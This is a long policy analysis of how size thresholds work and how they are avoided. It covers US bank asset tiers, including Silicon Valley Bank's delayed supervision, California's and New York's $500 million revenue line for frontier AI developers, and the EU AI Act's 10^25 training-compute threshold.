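*The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) uses quarterly data from 2016 to 2023. While the $50 billion threshold was in force, about three-quarters of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below it. When that threshold ended, the share fell, and banks crossed $50 billion about twice as often. But a new cluster of banks appeared below $100 billion, many of them at around $90 billion, and a weaker cluster appeared below $250 billion. The difference makes sense because a bank first becomes subject to Fed stress tests and special liquidity rules at $100 billion, and at $250 billion it mostly faces stricter versions of them.

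Few banks are this large, so few crossed either threshold. Four banks rose above $100 billion before the change and five did afterwards, while two rose above $250 billion before it and four did afterwards. Pandemic savings and inflation were also enlarging bank balance sheets in those years. The reform clearly stopped banks from keeping their assets below $50 billion to avoid the threshold. It is harder to tell whether several smaller steps cause less avoidance than one large step at the same starting size, because the reform also doubled the size at which the duties began and made them lighter.

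### Silicon Valley Bank's long runway

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. Its parent group tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as investment in startups surged, and had about $212 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of the deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover. On March 8, the group announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on March 10. California's regulator closed the bank that morning.

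SVB was in Category IV, the least strict of the four categories, and most of that category's requirements applied to it only after a delay. The group passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, but the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure describes a long "runway" before the stricter standards applied. The review also sets out the requirements SVB would have faced without the 2018 law and the 2019 rule.

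| Requirement | Rules in force | Earlier rules |
|---|---|---|
| First capital plan | April 2022 | April 2019 |
| First stress test by the Fed | 2024, then every two years | 2020, then every year |
| Internal liquidity stress tests | Quarterly, from July 2022 | Monthly |
| Enough liquid assets for 30 days of heavy withdrawals | Reduced version, from late 2023 | Full version |
| Unrealized losses on securities available for sale | Did not reduce capital | Reduced capital |

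Averaging assets over four quarters further delays the duties for a bank growing this fast. A bank that triples in two years at a steady rate has about $121 billion in assets by the time its four-quarter average reaches $100 billion. The transition periods that followed were fixed, however quickly the bank grew. In December 2022, SVB's short-term borrowing and similar funding passed a separate $50 billion limit that triggered the reduced liquidity requirement, but the requirement was not due to take effect until the fourth quarter of 2023. By contrast, the SEC's on-ramp for newly listed companies ends early if a company grows too large to qualify.

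The Federal Reserve's review estimates that SVB would have fallen short of the full liquidity requirement by about $8 billion in December 2022 and $14 billion in February 2023. Counting its unrealized losses would have cut its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%. The review concludes that the 2018 and 2019 changes "combined to create a weaker regulatory framework", and that the transition periods delayed requirements that might have made the bank more resilient. It acknowledges that under the earlier rules SVB might have limited its size or its foreign business to avoid the strictest requirements.

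The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) failure lists the bank's board and managers first among the causes. SVB had exceeded its internal limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In 2022 its managers responded to one breach by changing the assumptions in their model, and they removed hedges that would have paid off as rates rose. The Fed's supervisors had 31 open findings against SVB when it failed, about three times the number at similar banks, but did not force it to act quickly. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* accepts the criticism of managers and supervisors but rejects the blame placed on the 2018 reform, and instead blames inflation and the Fed's interest rate increases.

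Some facts support this contrary view. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*, the harshest scenario in the Fed's 2022 stress test assumed that interest rates on government debt would fall, so SVB could have passed the test and still been ruined by rising rates. Another $14 billion in liquid assets would not have covered withdrawals of $40 billion one day and $100 billion the next. The earlier rules might have helped mainly by exposing the problems sooner, since they would have required SVB to publish its liquidity ratio every quarter.

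But the supervisory failure was partly a threshold problem too. The Fed assigns banks to separate supervisory groups by size, with a boundary at $100 billion. About eight people supervised SVB until it crossed into the large-bank group in 2021, when the number rose to 20. The new team needed time to learn about the bank, received a six-month extension for its first ratings, and hesitated to downgrade a bank that the previous team had just rated satisfactory. A separate review by the Fed's inspector general, Federal Reserve OIG (2023), similarly found that supervision had not kept up with SVB's growth and that the Fed had handled the move between groups poorly.

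The delay probably did not cause SVB's failure by itself, but it meant that the bank faced its lightest oversight while its risks were growing fastest. A delay set as a number of years would leave a wider gap between oversight and risk for an AI developer that grows faster than SVB did.

### Raising and indexing the thresholds

Inflation gradually lowers the real value of a threshold set in dollars. Marsh and Jacobs report that US prices rose by about 40% between 2010 and 2024, so a bank with $7.2 billion in assets in 2010 would have crossed $10 billion by growing only as fast as prices. Some thresholds already rise with inflation, including the one below which a bank counts as small under the Community Reinvestment Act. That threshold is $1.649 billion for 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Banks Get New Size Labels Under Inflation-Boosted CRA Thresholds* (2026).

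Banks want the same treatment for the 2019 categories. In a June 2026 letter, bank associations asked the Fed to raise the thresholds to reflect inflation and economic growth since 2019, index them automatically, and reconsider the number of categories (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). A *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026) had made a similar request to the three federal bank regulators in February. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said on June 4 that the Fed was working to keep its thresholds appropriately calibrated. Adjusting them for economic growth could ease the rules for six large banks, according to Risk.net's analysis, *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*.

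The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has proposed a much larger change. Its "heightened standards" for risk management apply from $50 billion in assets. In December 2025 it proposed raising that threshold to $700 billion, which would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to 8, according to PolicyRisk (2025). A national bank as large as SVB was when it failed would then normally be exempt.

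The choice of index matters over time. If the $10 billion threshold had risen with prices since 2010, it would have been about $14 billion by 2024. The economy also grew by more than 40% after inflation, so a threshold tied to its total size in dollars would have been close to $20 billion. Indexing to prices keeps the exemption for banks of the same real size, while indexing to the economy keeps it for banks of the same size relative to the economy, which makes sense if the harm from a failure depends on how much of the economy a bank serves.

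Indexing keeps a threshold from unfairly catching banks that have grown only in nominal terms, but it may also make it easier for banks to keep avoiding the threshold. A bank that wants to stay just below a fixed threshold has to shrink in real terms every year, which helps explain why so few stayed below $10 billion for long. If the threshold rose with the economy, a bank could grow at an ordinary pace and stay just below it indefinitely.

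## The $500 million revenue line in California and New York

Bank regulators set their thresholds in assets, which each bank reports every quarter. California and New York instead classify developers of the largest AI models by training compute and then by revenue, although some of these companies sell very little and others have multiplied their sales within a year. Both states set the revenue threshold at $500 million. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

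### Two tiers of duties

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun training, a foundation model (a general-purpose model that can be adapted to many tasks) with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

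Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. An incident counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The text of the law, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), divides the duties as follows.

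| Subject | Every frontier developer | Further duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | None | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it yearly, and justify any material change within 30 days |
| Report on each new model | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and contact details | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
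| Risks from using models internally | None | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers | An anonymous internal channel, with quarterly briefings for directors |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

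The last row adds to the difference in duties between the tiers. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law, but the penalty section covers only large frontier developers. The smaller developer's employees can still sue if it retaliates against them.

The preceding-year test delays the further duties for a fast-growing company. A developer with $499 million of revenue in 2026 stays in the lower tier throughout 2027, even if its revenue that year doubles to nearly $1 billion or grows fivefold to nearly $2.5 billion. The further duties then begin on January 1, 2028, with no additional transition period, so the delay is much shorter than Silicon Valley Bank's, but an AI developer can grow a great deal in 12 months.

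Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner. All of their revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI. A small lab owned by a supermarket chain would become a large frontier developer as soon as it began a big enough training run. The law does not set a percentage of shares at which control begins, so it is somewhat unclear whether large minority investors count as affiliates.

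The threshold is not indexed to inflation, but California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of both tiers. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Revenue makes coverage predictable, since a company knows last year's sales before it starts training, but outsiders often can't check a private company's revenue. Only the legislature can act on the department's recommendations. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026) still lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces in carrying out the law.

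### From $100 million to $500 million

California's first attempt at such a law, SB 1047, had no revenue threshold and would have covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

SB 53 originally defined a large developer by compute alone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Amendments in early September raised it to $500 million and created the lower tier. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the increase among several concessions to the bill's opponents but does not explain how legislators chose the figure. The September amendments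 also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The final law raised the threshold but tightened the rules for some smaller developers. Under the July amendments, a frontier developer with $50 million in revenue would have been exempt from the main duties. The final law requires it to publish a short report on each new model and to report incidents. The higher threshold mainly benefited developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, which moved from the full duties to the basic ones.

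### New York adopts the same threshold

New York's legislature first chose a different measure of size. The original RAISE Act, as JD Supra describes it, defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A company with no sales could therefore count as large, and a company that crossed the threshold could not drop back below it, because cumulative spending never falls.

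A 2026 amendment replaced this test with California's revenue threshold and cut maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The new effective date is in the codified law, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

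The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, copies most of SB 53's definitions and both of its tiers. It differs in some of the duties:

- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, not 15 days.
- A large frontier developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that identifies its main owners. It must renew the statement at least every two years.
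- Large frontier developers share the running costs of the state office that administers the law.
- That office can add reporting requirements by regulation.

The last two items make the cost of crossing the threshold harder to predict. The bill does not specify how large the office will be or how it will calculate each company's share. If the office cost $10 million a year to run and ten companies split that equally, each would owe $1 million a year.

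Because California and New York use the same threshold, a company has only one revenue figure to watch, but crossing it triggers both states' duties at once. Complying with both laws should cost well under twice as much as complying with California's alone, because the frameworks and model reports overlap almost completely.

### The argument over the threshold

Shortly before SB 53 passed, Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, set out the main objections to a revenue threshold in *More on SB 53* (2025). He argues that such a threshold creates a cliff that distorts growth, and cites the French rules that apply at 50 employees. He adds that it could leave fewer companies growing large enough to compete with the leaders, and that large buyers might outsource the regulated work to exempt suppliers.

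Chilson's second objection is that the law gives large companies outside the AI industry a reason to license a frontier model rather than train one. About 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024, and any of them would face the full duties if it trained such a model. Chilson concedes that nearly all of them would license one anyway, because training a frontier model is expensive and difficult.

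A rough calculation supports the concession. If an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, before salaries and failed experiments. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would add 7% to that in the first year. A retailer willing to spend $140 million on its own model might reconsider at $150 million, but few retailers are close to spending that much on a model. These companies also have no reason to limit their sales because of the revenue threshold, since they are already far above it.

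The third objection, and the most serious for safety, is that a law about dangerous capabilities should also apply to startups, because a model is no safer when a company with few customers trains it. Chilson thinks SB 53's costs exceed its benefits for developers of any size, and raises this objection only to show that the exemption contradicts the law's purpose. Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, made a similar argument in a joint letter that the September analysis reproduces. Some of their members are among the largest AI developers and would gain if smaller rivals faced the same duties. The letter also describes the bill as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue, omitting the lower tier of developers that the bill also covers.

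The trade groups could cite the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cautioned against generic thresholds based on a developer's properties. Such thresholds can miss small companies with influential models and catch established companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The report's example of a small but influential developer was DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

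According to figures DeepSeek published, its V3 model of December 2024 took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to train, about 3% of SB 53's compute threshold. SB 53 would therefore not have treated it as a frontier model, whatever the company's revenue. This makes DeepSeek a poor example of what the revenue threshold misses. It is evidence of the limits of compute thresholds, a problem that also affects the European Union's law.

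Supporters defend the exemption mainly by citing cost. According to the September analysis, the two tiers are meant to put heavier duties on developers with more resources while keeping a minimum for all. Anthropic, an AI developer with revenue already well above $500 million, wrote in its letter of support that smaller companies were less likely to build powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. Chilson partly agrees, because an expensive compliance program could protect the leading companies from competition.

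Anthropic's point about smaller companies may be true in general, but it supports the revenue threshold less than it seems to. That threshold matters only for companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, because the compute threshold excludes the rest. The case for a separate revenue threshold therefore has to be that the further duties would cost a low-revenue frontier developer too much, not that its models are weak.

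California's legislature found that smaller developers' models, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." Chilson advises companies that rely on the exemption to plan for it to narrow or disappear. A company that took this advice would have less reason to reorganize its business around the threshold.

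### Would a challenger stop growing at $500 million?

The answer depends first on what compliance costs, and no one appears to have published an estimate of the yearly cost of either law. Chilson calls compliance programs on this scale expensive but gives no figure, and the September analysis does not estimate a cost to developers. Anthropic's letter suggests that SB 53 added little cost for the leading companies, because it mostly turned their existing practices into legal duties. But a challenger without a safety framework would have to build one.

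An assumed cost of $10 million a year is probably too high, since it would pay for 20 specialists at $500,000 each. It may also exceed the penalty for ignoring the paperwork. If a company failed to publish its framework, two model reports and four quarterly summaries, and each counted as one violation, the maximum penalty in California would be $7 million. Most companies would still comply, because open defiance would alarm customers and make stricter laws more likely.

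With a $10 million cost and a 40% profit margin on additional revenue, the dominated range, where a company would earn more profit by staying just below the threshold, is $10 million divided by 0.4, or $25 million. A company whose sales double every year crosses this range in about 26 days, while one growing 10% a year takes about six months. At a 5% margin, the range would widen to $200 million. The threshold could therefore hold back a slow-growing, low-margin reseller, but a company that trains frontier models hardly fits that description.

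| Yearly compliance cost | Margin on additional revenue | Dominated range | Time to cross it if revenue doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 40% | $2.5 million | 3 days |
| $10 million | 40% | $25 million | 26 days |
| $10 million | 5% | $200 million | 177 days |

AI developers have sometimes grown much faster than this. Anthropic reported that its annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion that August. At that growth rate, a company would go from $500 million to $525 million in about a week.

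The test counts revenue over a calendar year, not the rate of sales on a given day, so a fast-growing company can skip the dominated range of $500 million to $525 million. A company that goes from $300 million one year to $600 million the next never reports a total inside it. If companies double their revenue every year and their starting revenues are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 7% of them will report a total in that range.

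Those few companies could stay in the lower tier by delaying a little revenue. Suppose a developer expects $510 million in revenue for 2027. If it moves a $10 million license from December to January, it reports exactly $500 million and stays in the lower tier for all of 2028, when its revenue may pass $1 billion. It only has to wait a few weeks for the payment. This response is plausible, because listed American companies seem to have timed news around the day that determined their Sarbanes-Oxley status. It would be harder for a developer that charges customers by use, because its revenue builds up every day. The economic damage would be small, but the state would lose a year of risk summaries from a company that was growing very quickly.

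### Companies that live on investment

The dominated-range formula assumes that a company tries to maximize this year's profit. Many AI developers lose money and pay for training with investors' capital. If a company loses money on each additional sale, the margin in the formula is negative and the result is meaningless, because a company maximizing this year's profit would stop selling at any size, with or without a regulation.

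Investors accept the losses because they expect the company to be worth more later, and they often judge its prospects by how fast revenue grows. Suppose they value a developer at 20 times its revenue. A compliance cost of $10 million a year forever, discounted at 10%, reduces the company's value by $100 million. Giving up $5 million of revenue would reduce it by the same amount. The developer would then gain from staying below the line only if its revenue would otherwise be less than $5 million above it, instead of $25 million. If investors came to think the company had stopped growing, its value would fall by far more.

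Heavily funded companies can also be powerful while having so little revenue that they don't need to limit it. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, at $32 billion in April 2025. It had no product, and its founders had said they would not sell one before building superintelligence. Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025, before releasing a product. Reflection AI raised $2 billion that October to train frontier models and release them openly. At the chip prices assumed above, $2 billion would pay for about 14 training runs of 10^26 operations.

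None of the three had announced a model of that size when it raised the money, so they were potential rather than existing low-revenue frontier developers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the clearest example of a company that had reached frontier scale on modest sales. Outside estimates put its Grok 3 model, released in February 2025, well above 10^26 operations. Its AI business reportedly took in about $107 million in the third quarter of 2025, a pace of less than $500 million a year. But xAI had combined with the social network X in March 2025, and X's revenue was more than $2 billion a year, so the affiliate rule put xAI in the upper tier. On these figures, the lower tier may have had few members, or none, when SB 53 took effect.

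A lab without products would be a difficult case for both laws. The model report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others, and only large frontier developers must submit summaries of risks from internal use. A lab that trained a very capable model and used it privately to design the next one would have to produce neither. It would still have to report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, but would face no civil penalty for failing to report. New York's original test, based on compute spending, would have put such a lab in the upper tier.

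### Restructuring instead of stalling

A company that could gain from the exemption would be more likely to change its contracts or ownership than its sales. Large buyers could outsource the training, as Chilson feared. For example, a bank that wanted its own frontier model could pay an independent startup to train one. The startup would be the frontier developer and would stay in the lower tier if its total revenue were no more than $500 million.

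Whether the bank could then customize the model without taking on duties of its own depends on two definitions. A frontier model's compute includes the original training run and later changes, so a reader of Chilson's essay asked whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model is responsible for the whole total. Chilson said it is not. That reading fits the text better, because a frontier developer is defined as a person who has personally used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations.

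The form of payment also affects which tier a developer falls into. License fees are revenue, so a startup that received $600 million in fees would enter the upper tier the following January. The same $600 million in exchange for new shares would not count, because selling shares raises capital, not revenue. The investor's own revenue would count only if its stake gave it control. A very large company could therefore finance a frontier developer, use its models and leave it in the lower tier, as long as it remained a minority owner. The aggregation rule does not prevent this arrangement, though it works well against a company that splits itself into subsidiaries.

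Buying the startup outright would have the opposite effect, because the buyer's revenue would count and the startup would normally enter the upper tier. The threshold can still encourage such a sale if the buyer already complies. But a saving of $10 million a year is worth about $100 million at a 10% discount rate, which is less than 1% of Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 valuation of $12 billion. Investors would rarely sell such a company for a saving that small.

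No developer is publicly known to have limited its revenue, postponed sales or reorganized since January 2026 to stay below the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that some observers worry companies will structure their operations to avoid it, but this is a prediction. Developers have also had little time to respond, because their status in 2026 depended on their 2025 revenue and Newsom signed the law only three months before that year ended. Revenue for 2026 will determine who faces the further duties in 2027.

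Avoidance would be hard to recognize because large technology companies were already making deals that stopped short of a purchase before SB 53 existed. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI startup Inflection and licensed its models, and Google made a similar arrangement with Character.AI. Observers generally linked these deals to merger review and the competition for talent. A similar deal in 2027 might have the same motives, and usually probably would, because the likely cost of compliance seems too small to motivate most such deals.

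New York may provide somewhat better evidence than California because its new office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed statements. SB 53 does not require California to name the companies in its upper tier. If a developer known for frontier models is missing from New York's list, researchers will at least know to examine its revenue and ownership.

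## The European Union's training-compute line

In California, a developer without much revenue avoids the heavier duties however large its models are. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has no such revenue threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's compute threshold. A startup with no customers can therefore face the full duties when it offers its first large model in the EU.

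### What changes at 10^25

The Act regulates providers, meaning anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed for them, and offers it in the EU under their own name. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how it interprets the Act in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning. As a rule of thumb, the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

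Every provider of such a model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training used more than 10^25 operations, the provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

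The jump is larger for providers that release their models openly. Below the threshold, a provider that releases its model under a free and open-source license doesn't have to write the documentation. It loses that exemption at 10^25, where the systemic-risk duties also begin.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at €500 million of revenue, so companies below that level risk a larger share of their revenue. For a developer with €50 million in revenue, the maximum is 30%.

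### Notifying the Commission, or arguing back

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. Developers allocate chips long before they use them, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 floating-point operations does not have to notify the Commission but must keep checking its compute against the threshold.

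With its notification, a provider can argue that its model is an exception. It has to show that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, for example with actual or forecast benchmark scores. Safety measures don't count, because the Commission considers them a way to manage the risk, not evidence that it is absent. The duties apply while the Commission decides. If it agrees, they end on the day it says so.

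The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), the size and quality of the training data, and the amount of compute. The provider must comply from the day it learns of the decision and can ask for a reassessment after six months.

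These powers make the threshold less decisive in both directions. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 operations might still face the duties, and one that uses 1.1 × 10^25 might escape them. This should discourage developers from trimming a training run to get under the threshold, provided they expect the Commission to use its powers.

### How to count to 10^25

A developer can estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running for 30 days at 40% of peak, perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations.

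The other method starts from the model. For most language models, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

Deciding which operations to count toward the total is harder. The Act counts activities meant to improve a model before its release, and the guidelines interpret this as follows.

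| Activity | Counts toward the total? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights go into the final one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model that teaches this one | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers | No |
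| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Failed experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations. A private model with 400 billion parameters generated 5 trillion of those tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 4 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 1.03 × 10^25. If the developer published the synthetic text, the counted total would fall back to 6.3 × 10^24, even though the model would be the same.

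The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, so a provider that reports 9.5 × 10^24 in good faith may have used more than 1.2 × 10^25.

### A threshold for models instead of companies

A company can't lower a model's training compute by splitting itself in two, so the EU doesn't need an aggregation rule like California's for this threshold. Outsourcing the training also does little to help a company avoid the EU's rules. If a bank paid a startup to train a model and then offered the model to the public under the bank's own name, the bank would be the provider under EU law, whereas the startup would be the frontier developer under California's law.

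Developers also control compute more precisely than most companies control their size. A developer sets its compute budget in advance and can stop a run at any time, whereas a listed company can't be sure of its share price on the day that decides its status. But a developer can't undo a finished run the way a company can shrink for a year to escape a duty, although publishing private synthetic data might still lower the counted total.

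Finally, outsiders rarely know how much compute was used to train a model. Banks publish their assets every quarter, but many AI developers disclose neither the size of their models nor the hardware they used.

A developer that would otherwise slightly exceed the threshold should therefore find it easy to stay below the line. At the chip prices assumed for California, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million. A developer that planned to use 1.2 × 10^25 and stopped at the threshold would save nearly $3 million and have a slightly weaker model.

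### Ways to stay below

**More efficient training.** Better data and algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the developer that cut its run from 1.2 × 10^25 to 10^25 operations could make up the difference by waiting about two months. Matching a run of 5 × 10^26 operations with only 10^25 would mean waiting almost four years, and rivals would have improved their own models in the meantime.

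Efficiency also saves money, so developers would pursue it without any law. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research center, says they have generally spent the savings on bigger models instead of cutting their compute. But it warns that a threshold could steer research toward methods that need less counted compute. A threshold could discourage merging two separately trained models, for instance, because the compute of both can be added together without a proportional gain in ability.

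Lower running costs are reason enough to build a small model. Developers often train one on the output of a larger model, a technique called distillation, and the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count toward the small model's total. If the developer also sells the larger model, the duties apply to that model. If the developer keeps it private, it is less clear whether they apply. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market when that use is essential to providing a product, but it hasn't specified in its guidelines whether training another model qualifies.

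A system can also use more computation when it answers, by writing a long chain of reasoning first or by producing many answers and picking the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty based on this computation. It suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model uses enough computation when it answers.

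That illustrates what may be possible, but there are limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that many of these techniques stop helping after a certain point and that further gains take a good deal of research. It suggests adding a lower threshold, such as 10^24, for models trained to benefit from extra computation.

The approach can also require a lot of computation. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so generating 50 trillion tokens takes as much computation as a 10^25 training run. A developer with a few demanding customers might accept the extra computation, but one with millions of users would usually do better to train the model longer. Developers also use these techniques in models that are probably well above the threshold, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, so the techniques' popularity is only weak evidence that developers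 are trying to avoid it.

A company could build several specialized models, each trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and send each question to the most suitable one. Erben and colleagues would not add up the compute of such a group, because it can typically do little more than its best members. But if the company combines the models' weights into one model, the Commission counts the training compute of all of them. The researchers saw no evidence that developers were combining models to hide compute.

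Two companies can also split the training. If one trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25. But the second company normally takes on no provider duties, because it added less than a third of the original compute.

A developer can also prohibit anyone from distributing or using its model in the EU. If another company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, that company becomes the provider.

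Most of these choices have an ordinary business explanation. It would be stronger evidence of avoiding the threshold if a developer lowered its counted compute without lowering its costs. For example, it might publish synthetic data that it would normally keep secret, or end a run at 9.9 × 10^24 operations with chips and money to spare. By contrast, switching to less precise arithmetic makes training cheaper but doesn't change the count, because the Commission counts every operation equally.

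### Do models bunch below the threshold?

The best public data for testing this come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. In mid-2025, it listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10^25 operations in training, and it gave numerical estimates for 25 of them.

| Estimated training compute | Models |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 × 10^25 | 9 |
| 2 to 4 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 4 to 8 × 10^25 | 4 |
| 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^26 | 1 |
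| Above 1.6 × 10^26 | 1 |

Six of the models are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, where it would have been easiest to get under the threshold. They are only weak evidence against avoidance, because their developers trained them before the duties began and so had much less reason to stay under the threshold.

The list also can't show whether models cluster just below the threshold, because Epoch AI was searching for models above it. The list includes 22 more models that are probably below 10^25, but their estimates are too uncertain to rule out that they exceed it. Near 10^26, four models have estimates between 5.0 and 6.4 × 10^25, and the next highest estimate is 1.5 × 10^26, for Claude Opus 4. With so few models, that gap could easily be due to chance.

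The errors are a bigger problem. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that used 9 × 10^24 operations could therefore be estimated at 4 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents its wider database, gives a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction even for "confident" entries, and a factor of 31 for "speculative" ones.

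Whether Inflection-2.5 falls below the threshold depends on how its training compute is estimated. Its developer said that training used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, below the threshold. Epoch AI instead listed the model at 10^25, because it outperformed an earlier model for which the developer had reported that amount.

No published study appears to have tested for bunching in training compute. The public estimates are too rough to show whether it occurs, because they could not detect a developer cutting a run's compute by 10% or 20%.

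The Commission could get better figures, because it can request technical documentation from providers on either side of the threshold, including those that never had to notify it. Even with exact figures, though, there would be few models to count. If ten models would normally fall in some range, chance alone would often move the count by three.

### A fixed number while training runs grow

The compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The largest known training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 50 times the EU's threshold of 10^25.

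A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10^25 by the end of 2028 (90% interval: 103 to 306) and that 81 will have passed 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with roughly 10 in its slower scenario and 80 in its faster one.

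Improving efficiency has the opposite effect. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, matching a model trained with 10^25 operations in August 2024 would take about 9 × 10^23 operations in December 2026. Halving times of 5 to 14 months give a range of 2 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^24. The current rate could be quite different, because Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023, and Erben and colleagues note that measuring efficiency at the scale of the leading models is prohibitively expensive.

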